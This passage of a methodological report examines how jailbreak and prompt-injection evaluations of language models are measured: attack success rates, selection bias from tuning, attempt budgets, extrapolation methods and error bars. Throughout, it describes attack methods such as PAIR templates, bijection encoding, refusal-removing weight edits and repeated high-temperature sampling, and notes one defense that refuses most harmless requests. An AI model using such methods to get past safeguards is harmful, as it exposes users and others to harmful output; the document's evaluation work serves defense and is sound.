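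However, adaptive attacks vary in strength from paper to paper. Nasr and colleagues measured an ASR of 71% against PIGuard under adaptive attack. He and colleagues measured 50% on Qwen3-4B and 35% on Llama-3.1-8B, and Ma and colleagues measured 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini. The fixed attacks had never succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. The tests used different models, tasks and budgets, and Ma and colleagues' attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked.

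This affects how far RETA's low rates can be trusted. The strongest attack that He and colleagues ran succeeded in only 57.5% of cases on the undefended Qwen3-4B, even though they had selected cases in which that model was vulnerable. It reached 25% against MetaSecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Some attacks may have failed because the small models couldn't carry out the attacker's tasks. But the attacks may also have been weaker, in which case a better-resourced attacker would succeed against RETA more often than the table suggests.

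Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks can also exaggerate the difference between them. He and colleagues report that on Qwen3-4B, the highest ASR against each defense averaged 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on the 40 selected for vulnerability. The highest ASR also rose on the undefended model, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so some of the 20-point gap must come from harder test cases or generally stronger attacks rather than from adapting to the defenses.

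On GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues found five defenses that kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. Their adaptive attack regained some success against four of the five but not against Progent, which limits tool calls. Progent barely lowered average ASR in the earlier tests with planted false information, so its strength depends heavily on what the attacker is trying to do. Nasr and colleagues note that even if researchers try as hard as possible to break a defense and fail, they haven't proved that it is robust.

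### No single strongest attack

If one attack were always the strongest, researchers could run that one and skip the rest. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is so in *INSEP*, a paper named after their own defense. They used an unusually large grid of seven defenses, five attacks and eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, and the fifth writes the beginning of the model's reply for it.

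No attack was strongest across all defenses and base models. Heretic was the strongest on all eight undefended models, but against the INSEP defense, SOM was strongest on four of the eight. The LAT defense was nearly immune to two attacks and badly vulnerable to two others. Brugere and colleagues conclude that if an evaluation used only one attack, its ranking of defenses would depend on which attack it used.

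The next table shows what an attacker gains by choosing which attack to use. A classifier scores how far each response complies with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. The first two columns use the published averages over the eight models. The last column is calculated from the results for each model, by averaging the scores of the strongest attack on each one.

| Defense | Mean of five attacks | One attack for all models | Strongest attack on each model |
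|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.148 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.506 | 0.602 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.520 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.820 | 0.820 |

LAT looks safer than ART on the mean but less safe in the other two columns. Against ART, four attacks were each the strongest on at least one model. ACE, the attack with the highest average score against ART, was not the strongest on any of the eight models. Even the last column does not give the worst case for each request, because the attacker still has to use the same attack for every request to a given model.

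A model can also have a low harm score because it no longer works. On the smallest Llama model, LAT's harm score was close to zero, but the model also refused about 87% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore rank defenses by a composite score that multiplies safety by measures of usefulness. They calculate a breadth score using average harm and an exposure score using the highest harm. INSEP scores highest on both, with 0.799 for breadth and 0.741 for exposure. The defense RR scores slightly higher than ART on breadth (0.563 vs. 0.556) but much lower on exposure (0.323 vs. 0.403).

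### Why the best run looks better than it is

The maximums so far are taken over choices an attacker could make. A researcher who tries several configurations and reports the best one is also taking a maximum, but over measurements that contain random error. The configuration with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate how well it performs. Statisticians call this selection bias.

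Suppose nine configurations of an attack all truly succeed 50% of the time, and a researcher runs each on 100 requests. Each measured rate will typically miss 50% by about 5 points in one direction or the other. The highest of the nine will be about 57% on average. With 36 configurations, it will be about 61%. For *k* equally good configurations with true rate *p*, the expected best result is roughly

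$$p + c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *c* is the average maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.49 for nine draws and 2.12 for 36. With 1,000 requests in place of 100, the best of nine would show about 52% and the best of 36 about 53%, so a larger test is one way to limit the problem.

These figures assume that the configurations' errors are independent. In practice, researchers usually run all the configurations on the same requests, so an easy batch raises every rate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of nine configurations has a measured rate of about 55%. Picking the best of several seeds for one configuration has the same effect as picking the best configuration.

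For a defense, the researcher picks the lowest rate, and the bias makes a method that does nothing look effective. If the undefended model has an ASR of 50% and nine versions of a defense all do nothing, the lowest measured rate will be about 43%. The paper could then report a 7-point reduction, but someone who repeated the test with that version would most likely find no effect.

### Nine configurations of one attack, and 36 of another

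Most attacks have settings, and papers often report only the result from the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured how much this leaves out. They took 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, spread over its seven categories of harm, and scored the responses with HarmBench's classifier.

In their first test, Maple and colleagues used PAIR, which comes with three templates that set its rewriting model's style of persuasion. They ran each template for one, two and three rounds of rewriting, giving nine configurations. The first four rows of the table show the results on Mistral-7B, in percent. The last row is this report's calculation of what the union would be if the three templates succeeded independently.

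| Template | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 19 | 42 | 53 |
| Logical appeal | 17 | 31 | 55 |
| Authority endorsement | 24 | 47 | 69 |
| Any of the three (union) | 48 | 75 | 88 |
| Union if independent | 49 | 79 | 93 |

The best configuration reached 69%, the mean of all nine was 39.7%, and at three rounds at least one template succeeded on 88% of requests. Maple and colleagues propose two measures to report beside the best ASR. Union coverage is the share of requests on which any tested configuration succeeds, which is the worst case per request applied to the settings of a single attack. The variant sensitivity measure is

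$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of them works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B it is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425.

The second test used bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Two settings with six values each gave 36 configurations.

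| Attack and model | Best | Mean | Union | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.425 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.842 |

Chance explains little of the gap between the best result and the mean. The nine PAIR results on Mistral-7B range from 17% to 69%, far more than random error on 100 requests would produce, and the authority template, which scored the 69%, also came first on Qwen3-0.6B at every number of rounds. The 69% may still be a few points too high, because Maple and colleagues selected the template on the same requests they used to measure it.

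The variant sensitivity measure depends on which settings researchers include, and they could raise it by adding settings that are bound to fail. Much of PAIR's 0.425 comes from including runs that stopped after one or two rounds, although an attacker would not choose to stop that early. Among the three templates at three rounds, the mean is 59% and the measure falls to 0.145.

Bijection learning is a more extreme case. By the paper's definition of the settings, the best configuration on each of the three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not encoded. Mistral-7B's 81% may therefore reflect how often it answers plain requests more than the effect of the code. The best result on Mistral-7B is 28% when the six configurations with no encoding are left out. A row for plain requests would have made this easier to see.

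Maple and colleagues take the union as evidence that the templates are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests. But the last row of the PAIR table shows that independent successes would give unions as high or slightly higher. Three templates also get three times as many attempts as one. Running a single template three times might have raised coverage by a similar amount, but the study did not include that comparison. The judge's false positives also accumulate in a union. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, independently each time, a request that never really succeeds has about a 30% chance of counting as broken after 36 configurations.

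Even so, 69% understates how many of these requests PAIR could get through. A defender who blocked only the best template would leave others that work, and 88% is the more useful figure for someone who wants to know how many requests are at risk.

### Whether the best case is the right thing to report

Maple and colleagues say the strongest counterargument is that an attacker will use the best configuration, so the best attack success rate (ASR) is the right number to report. They reply that this number is correct but incomplete. It doesn't distinguish an attack that works with almost any settings from one that works only after a long search, and it leaves out requests on which only other configurations succeed.

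The second half of this reply is convincing because it concerns what an attacker can do. The first half depends on whether attackers know the best settings in advance. Maple and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks, one with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, the other with 50% and 0.2, which gives mean ASRs of 16% and 40%. If a paper has published the settings that produced the 80%, anyone can copy them, and the first attack is more dangerous despite its lower mean.

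The mean matters more when the best settings change from one target to the next, as they did in the bijection tests. The configuration that reached 81% on Mistral-7B reached 37% on Qwen3-0.6B, where the best was 52%, and 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, where the best was 17%. An attacker who copied Mistral's settings to Llama would have had to search again. The effort that search takes is part of how strong the attack is, and the best ASR doesn't measure it.

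Some papers already publish results for several configurations, usually to justify the one they chose. Readers can calculate a mean from these results but not the union, which requires knowing which requests succeeded under each configuration. Maple and colleagues point out that researchers who report a best configuration have normally run the others already, so publishing the full results takes little extra work.

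### Under-tuned competitors

Selection bias distorts a comparison most when only one side benefits from it. Suppose a new attack and an older one both truly succeed 50% of the time. Researchers try 36 configurations of the new attack on 100 requests and report the best result, but they run the older attack once, with the settings from its original paper. On average, the new attack will appear to lead by about 11 points. Real tuning widens the gap further, because settings chosen for one model often work poorly on another.

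Brugere and colleagues' main comparison uses default settings. To measure the effect of tuning, they also trained 100 versions each of INSEP and four rival defenses on the model Qwen2.5-7B. To save time, they ranked these versions by a score that included only two of the five attacks, then ran the full evaluation on the top three versions of each defense. The table shows the composite score (higher is better).

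| Defense | Default settings | Version the search ranked first | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.949 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| RR | 0.459 | 0.476 | 0.763 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

Tuning changed the order of the rivals. ART is the best of the four with default settings, AMRA is the best if one takes the search's top-ranked version, and RR is the best if one picks the highest of three final scores. RR gains 0.017 under the second method and 0.304 under the third, and a paper could report either result as "RR after tuning."

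INSEP stays ahead in all three comparisons, so the main conclusion holds, but the size of its lead over the next defense changes. The lead is 0.257 with default settings, 0.068 between first-ranked versions, and 0.186 between the best of three. INSEP's first-ranked version did worse than its default, which shows that the top-ranked version can be unreliable when the search and the final test measure different things. Each tuned score also comes from a single training run, while each default score is an average of three.

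Even with an equal number of trials, a new method can have an advantage because researchers usually develop it on the same models they later use for the comparison. Brugere and colleagues, for example, chose INSEP's training data by comparing combinations on Llama-3.2-1B, one of their eight test models. The published settings for the rival methods mostly come from work on other models. Brugere and colleagues reduced INSEP's advantage over ART by searching for a better learning rate for ART on two models.

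### Headline models picked afterwards

The same bias arises when researchers test several models and feature the one with the best result. Suppose a defense truly lowers ASR from 50% to 40% on each of five models, and the researchers measure both rates on separate samples of 100 requests. On average, the largest of the five measured reductions will be about 18 points. Featuring that model would overstate the 10-point effect by about 80% and suggest that the defense works especially well on it, although the true effect is the same on all five.

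Readers can rarely tell when researchers chose a headline model. The detailed results in the main text of Brugere and colleagues' paper are for Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which INSEP's composite score is highest (0.865 in the table covering all eight models). INSEP averages 0.799 across the eight and scores 0.629 on Mistral-7B, barely above ART's 0.614. Nothing in the paper indicates that the researchers picked Qwen2.5-7B for its result, and the main text also gives the score for every model. Without those other scores, a reader would expect about 0.86 on a new model, a score INSEP reached on only one of the eight tested.

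### Fresh test requests

The standard remedy for selection bias is to choose a configuration on one set of requests and measure it on another. In the example with nine equal configurations, the winner scores about 57% on the first set. Its expected score on 100 fresh requests is 50%, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. The new score still has random error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

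This works only if the researcher runs the fresh test once. A researcher who dislikes the result, adjusts the settings and tests again on the same requests is using those requests to choose the settings, and the bias returns. The fresh requests should also differ enough from the old ones. If half of them are rewordings of requests in the first set, a configuration that suited the first set by chance will probably suit those too.

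He and colleagues followed this approach for most of their choices. They trained RETA on three groups of tasks (shopping, GitHub and daily life), tuned the main settings on a validation portion of those, and tested on four other groups, such as banking and travel. They also kept the attacks used at the start of training separate from those in the final test. However, one test attack, ChatInject, played a part in development, because they cite results on it to explain their choice of training algorithm. The 2.92% does not include ChatInject, which is one of the five fixed attacks in the final test, not one of the six adaptive ones.

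Attacks also need to be tuned and scored on separate requests. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, three of the weight-editing attacks pick which layer of the model to work on by trying the candidates on 40 requests from the set used to score harm. This may make the attacks look slightly stronger than they would on new requests. It applies to all the defenses, so it probably affects their ranking less than their scores.

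A fair test on fresh requests lets the attacker search again on each one, because PAIR writes a new prompt for every request and a real attacker would do the same. The researchers must fix the procedure beforehand, including which attacks they will run, with which settings, and how they will combine the results. If they decide in advance to run three templates and count a request as broken when any of them succeeds, the union is a planned measurement of what that attacker can do. But if they run 36 configurations and then report the three that look best together, they have again chosen based on the results, and they need new requests to measure how well those three work.

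## The number of attempts allowed

Testing 36 configurations of an attack also gives it 36 attempts at each request. An attacker can get extra attempts more simply by resending the same prompt, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The attempt budget, *K*, is the number of responses an attacker may collect for one request before researchers decide whether the attack succeeded. The same attack on the same model can have an ASR of 1% or 63%, depending only on *K*.

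### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for 10, 63.4% for 100 and 95% for 299. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but some requests get two or three successes and about 37% get none.

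A one-shot ASR estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. A best-of-*K* ASR estimates how often an attacker with *K* attempts succeeds at least once. Comparing one with the other can make a useless defense look effective. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a paper that allowed ten attempts without the defense and one with it would report a fall from about 40% to 5%, even if the defense did nothing.

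Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a third quantity, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if a judge labels it harmful in all of *k* repeated evaluations. If the evaluations are independent, the probability of this is *p*^*k*, so a prompt that passes a single evaluation 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. This stricter standard suits a claim that a prompt works reliably, but it understates the risk from an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can keep trying.

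The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, repeating the prompt achieves nothing. An attack like PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure, may do better on later attempts than on the first.

### Equal averages, different risks

Requests differ in how often they succeed. If request *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ per attempt, the expected one-shot ASR over *n* requests is the mean of these probabilities, and the expected best-of-*K* ASR is

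$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

The one-shot ASR alone isn't enough to calculate this. The table shows three hypothetical models, each with a one-shot ASR of 1%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% on a tenth of requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 100% on a hundredth of requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

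An attacker with a script and a particular goal would prefer the first model, where repeated attempts work on any request. Repeating a request doesn't help on the third model, but anyone who happens to ask a question it fails on gets a harmful answer every time. The third model's weakness is also easier to find and fix.

Applying the formula to the average probability gives the highest best-of-*K* rate possible for that average. If some requests are more likely to succeed than others, the true rate is lower, because more of the extra attempts are wasted on requests that have already succeeded. A reader who knows only the one-shot ASR can therefore calculate an upper limit for *K* attempts, but the true rate may be far below it.

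The same problem affects defenses. Suppose each attempt of an attack has a 10% chance of success on every request. One defense halves that chance everywhere, while another makes half the requests immune and leaves the rest unchanged. Both lower the one-shot ASR from 10% to 5%, so they look equally good in a test that allows one attempt per request. With 100 attempts, the attack succeeds on 99.4% of requests against the first defense but only 50% against the second.

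### 392 responses against one

One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a method that had 392 responses per request and 31% for a rival that had one. Chouldechova and colleagues took this example from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others, which introduced an attack called generation exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it collected eight responses under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then chose the most promising of the 392, and a judge decided whether that one was harmful. The rival, GCG, ran for 500 steps to develop the text it adds to the request and then got a single response.

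If every request had the same chance of success per response, a chance of about 0.56% would be enough to produce an 89% success rate with 392 responses. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is more effective per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using different versions of the added text from its 500 steps.

To find out whether the settings themselves made the model less safe, they also collected 49 responses to each of the 100 requests under each setting. The one-shot ASR stayed around 20% under most settings, below GCG's 31%, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell on many requests but rose slightly above zero on others. These changes roughly canceled out in the one-shot average but raised the best-of-49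 ASR. Over 49 attempts, a small chance adds up quickly, while a request that was already likely to succeed will probably still succeed at least once.

Most of the attack's apparent strength on this model therefore came from asking many times at a fairly high temperature. The result was less clear on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-shot ASR also rose noticeably with temperature.

### Asking again as a baseline

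An attack that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain requests. Papers often compare it with a single plain request, which credits the attack with any success due to the extra attempts alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the number of attempts matters, using 160 requests from a large evaluation by Junjie Chu and others. That evaluation gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts, and the most successful one reached 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The plain requests, sent once without a jailbreak, succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the other jailbreaks in the original evaluation had scored below 60%.

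The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, the temperature of 2.0 is much higher than most users would choose, and the models are old. Still, the test shows that a sophisticated jailbreak may add little to what an attacker could get by repeating the request.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. By their strictest written criteria, none of the requests succeeded with one response each, but half did with 100 responses each. An informal check by hand gave a figure of about 42% instead, and some of the responses were incoherent. None of the eight jailbreaks in the study scored above 30% on this model by the same criteria, though they had at most 25 responses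 per request.

The 0% was not a mistake. If each response had a 0.69% chance of success on every request, 100 responses per request would succeed on about half of the requests, but a test with one response for each of the 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time. A 0% one-shot ASR on a small benchmark is therefore compatible with a high ASR for an attacker who repeats each request, though the judge's false positives also accumulate over the extra attempts.

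### Rankings that change with the budget

Nguyen and colleagues also show how a change in budget can reverse a ranking. They compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, using 50 requests to Vicuna:

| Test | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to five rounds each) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five rounds) |

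Rewriting led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. The revised test limited both attacks to five candidate responses per request. This equal limit isn't necessarily fairer, because rewriting lost most of its responses and four of its five starting points. Since each rewrite builds on the last, a search that starts badly may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the test can't separate the effect of allowing fewer responses from the effect of changing the search structure.

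The formula roughly estimates how much the number of searches could matter. If one search has a 16% chance of succeeding on every request, five independent searches would succeed on 58% of requests, close to the 64% in the original test. For DeepInception, a 32% chance on every request would give 85% after five attempts. The actual figure was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

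The revised test still did not give the two attacks equal resources. Rewriting also uses the target model to produce the new prompts and check for refusals, so it uses more resources than DeepInception to get five responses. Researchers comparing attacks by effort need to count this extra work, along with any other models and calculations an attack uses.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of attempts increased, although the attacks themselves stayed the same. ADV-LLM uses a trained model to write text that is added to the request, while text augmentation randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalization. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but text augmentation was ahead at 15 attempts. At 1,000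 attempts, text augmentation had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

More attempts helped ADV-LLM less than text augmentation because their chances of success varied differently across requests. According to the curves that Feng and colleagues fitted, ADV-LLM's average chance of success per attempt was about 27% and text augmentation's was about 15%. But ADV-LLM tended to work either very often or almost never on a given request, while text augmentation had a small but real chance on many more requests.

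### Predicting large budgets from small samples

Measuring a best-of-1,000 ASR directly can take up to 1,000 responses for every request. Feng and colleagues propose a method called SABER that predicts the ASR from fewer responses.

A simple way to make such a prediction is to measure each request's success rate and put it into the formula. This fails for requests with a very low chance of success. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The simple method would then predict that it never succeeds, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

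SABER avoids this by estimating how the chances are spread over all the requests together:

1. Researchers make *n* attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. They fit a Beta distribution to these counts. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The fit allows for the fact that a request with no successes may still have a small chance.
3. They start from the measured ASR at *n* attempts and use α to extend it to a larger number, *N*.

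The formula for the last step is

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of requests within 100 attempts. If α is 0.5, SABER predicts a success rate of 93.7% at 1,000 attempts. If α is 0.16, it predicts only 86.2%, because a small α means that many requests have a near-zero chance of success on each attempt. The formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that it grows rapidly.

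The evaluation of SABER covered 159 HarmBench requests and 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. It included 10,000 real attempts at each request in every combination, for comparison with the predictions. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's predictions of the best-of-1,000 ASR were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, for text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the actual figure was 88.6%. Its average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200.

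These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but they rest on several assumptions. SABER treats attempts at the same request as independent, with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from one attempt to the next. The Beta distribution also has to describe the requests reasonably well, and it passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. SABER's errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, which is the worse kind of error for a safety test. Feng and colleagues did not test it on the most expensive frontier models.

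Another problem is that under a Beta distribution no request is completely safe, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues describe a version with an extra term for the share of requests that never succeed, but a limited test can't easily distinguish these from requests that succeed once in 100,000 attempts.

In the paper's simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Most benchmarks have far fewer requests, so in practice researchers would use all of them and make more attempts at each.

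### Success-versus-budget curves

Researchers can avoid choosing a single *K* by publishing a success-versus-budget curve, which shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within each number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves, along with a baseline of plain requests given the same number of attempts. A defense paper would need four curves on one graph, showing the attack and the plain requests, each with and without the defense. Readers could then see whether the defense stops attacks or only delays them.

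The data cost little extra to collect. If an attack stops at its first success, researchers only need to record which attempt that was. If they collect a fixed number of responses and the order doesn't matter, they can calculate every smaller budget from the same data. With *c* successes in *n* responses to a request, the estimated chance that *K* of those responses include at least one success is

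$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

If one of 100 responses succeeds, for example, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 10%. Feng and colleagues cite this estimator from research on code generation, where only one of the generated programs needs to work.

A curve also shows how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given ASR. Text augmentation needed 484 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and SABER, using data from 200 attempts per request, predicted 466. The number of attempts is easier to relate to an attacker's costs than a success rate is, and it still distinguishes between defenses when every attack eventually succeeds.

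Some developers already publish a few points on such a curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every test case had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rate at 100 attempts is far lower, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

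These three points also show why it is worth measuring the success rate at 100 attempts, since extrapolating to it can be hard. A Beta distribution that matches the first two points predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, which is 22 percentage points too high. A simpler assumption fits much better. If 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of being broken per attempt and the other 37% can't be broken, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other assumptions could fit three points equally well, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the cases are safe.

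Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, separates results by setting as well as by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. Without extra safeguards, attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. If every attempt in every case had a 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in 79% of cases within eight attempts, so the cases that withstood early attempts were much more resistant than the one-shot rate suggests. The two 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test could have included as few as 14 cases.

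Most of Anthropic's competitors published less about repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, from an internal test with known attacks. Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's single score and Anthropic's 100-attempt figure measure different things, and a buyer who compared them would rate Anthropic lower because it tested more persistent attackers.

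## Random variation, seeds and error bars

If researchers ran the same attack on the same model twice, they would probably get slightly different success rates. Testing with new requests could change the result more, and testing a different set of models could change it even more. An error bar describes some of this variation but rarely all of it, so readers need to know which sources of variation it covers.

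### Where the variation comes from

The table lists six sources of variation and what researchers can learn about each from one run with one seed. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.

| Source | What could have turned out differently | What one run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Other requests might be easier or harder | The variation between requests, if they are a fair sample |
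| Target model's sampling | The model may answer the same prompt differently | Its effect, mixed in with the variation between requests |
| Attack's seed | The search may find a better or worse prompt | Its effect, also mixed in, but only if the attack searches separately for each request |
| Defense's training seed | Retraining gives a slightly different defense | Nothing |
| Judge's randomness | The same response may get a different verdict | Its effect, also mixed in |
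| Choice of models | Other models may respond differently | Nothing from one model, and a rough idea from several |

A single run shows chance effects that arise separately for each request, because they make results vary between requests, but it can't show a chance effect that all requests share. PAIR searches for a new prompt for each request, so chance affects each search separately. But when researchers train a defense only once, all the requests depend on the same training seed, and a lucky seed improves the defense's results on every one.

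"Mixed in" has an exact meaning when each request gets one response. If request *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the variance of the verdicts is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{differences between requests}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{chance in each response}}$$

An ASR of 50% could mean that half of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so rerunning the same requests would give 50% again. It could also mean that every request succeeds half the time, so a rerun of 100 requests could easily give 45% or 55%. We can't tell these cases apart from one response per request, though the error bar for a new sample of requests is the same in both.

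Many researchers avoid random sampling by making the model choose its most likely next word every time (a temperature of zero). Beyer and colleagues describe this as the dominant setup and object that real chatbots sample their responses, so a model that looks safe in such a test may still produce harmful answers in use. A temperature of zero also doesn't always make results repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at that setting. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such differences in wording can change whether a response is judged harmful, though they don't have to.

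Storing several responses per request makes it possible to separate some of these sources. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, kept verdicts on 100 responses to each of 100 requests. It uses them to estimate the variation from requests and from sampling, but notes that variation in the system running the model shows up only in a new run. In one repeat of a test, the attack succeeded at least once on 61 of the requests, and in another repeat on 59.

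### Intervals for a single rate

The simplest error bar covers only the sampling of requests and whatever chance effects are mixed in with it. For *s* successes on *n* requests, with $\hat p = s/n$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the whole test many times with new requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

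| Result | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 250 of 500 | 50% | 45.6% to 54.4% |

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly near zero. It gives an interval of −1.4% to 9.4% for 2 successes in 50, and 0% to 0% for no successes, which would mean that the attack never works. The Wilson interval shows that a defense with no failures on 50 requests could still let through about one request in 14.

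Beyer and colleagues make the same point with 75 successes on 150 requests, for which a similar method gives an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. They cite published evaluations that used as few as 40 requests. They also present the opposing view that a small test is enough when the effect is large, which is sometimes right. The self-reminder in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* cut successes on Mistral-7B from 10 to 2 out of 20 prompts. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates puts the reduction between 12 and 61 percentage points. Twenty prompts were enough to show that the reminder helped, according to the study's own judge, but not to estimate precisely how much.

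Researchers often estimate error bars by resampling instead of using a formula. They draw many new data sets at random from the existing results and measure how much the ASR varies among them. This can fail badly for a best-of-*K* ASR. A request with one success in 100 responses loses that success in about 37% of the redrawn sets, while a request with no successes can never gain one, so the redrawn rates are too low. *Depth, Not Breadth* checked its own intervals in a simulation where the true best-of-100 rate was 63.4%, and they contained that rate in only 4% of the simulated data sets. A Wilson interval over the 100 requests, counting each as broken or not, avoids this problem.

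### Several attacks on the same requests

Researchers often run several attacks on one set of requests and count every verdict as a separate observation. Five attacks on 50 requests give 250 verdicts, but these contain less information than one verdict on each of 250 different requests. Some requests are so mild that almost any attack gets them through, and a model may refuse others whatever the attack. If a sample happens to contain many mild requests, all five attacks look stronger.

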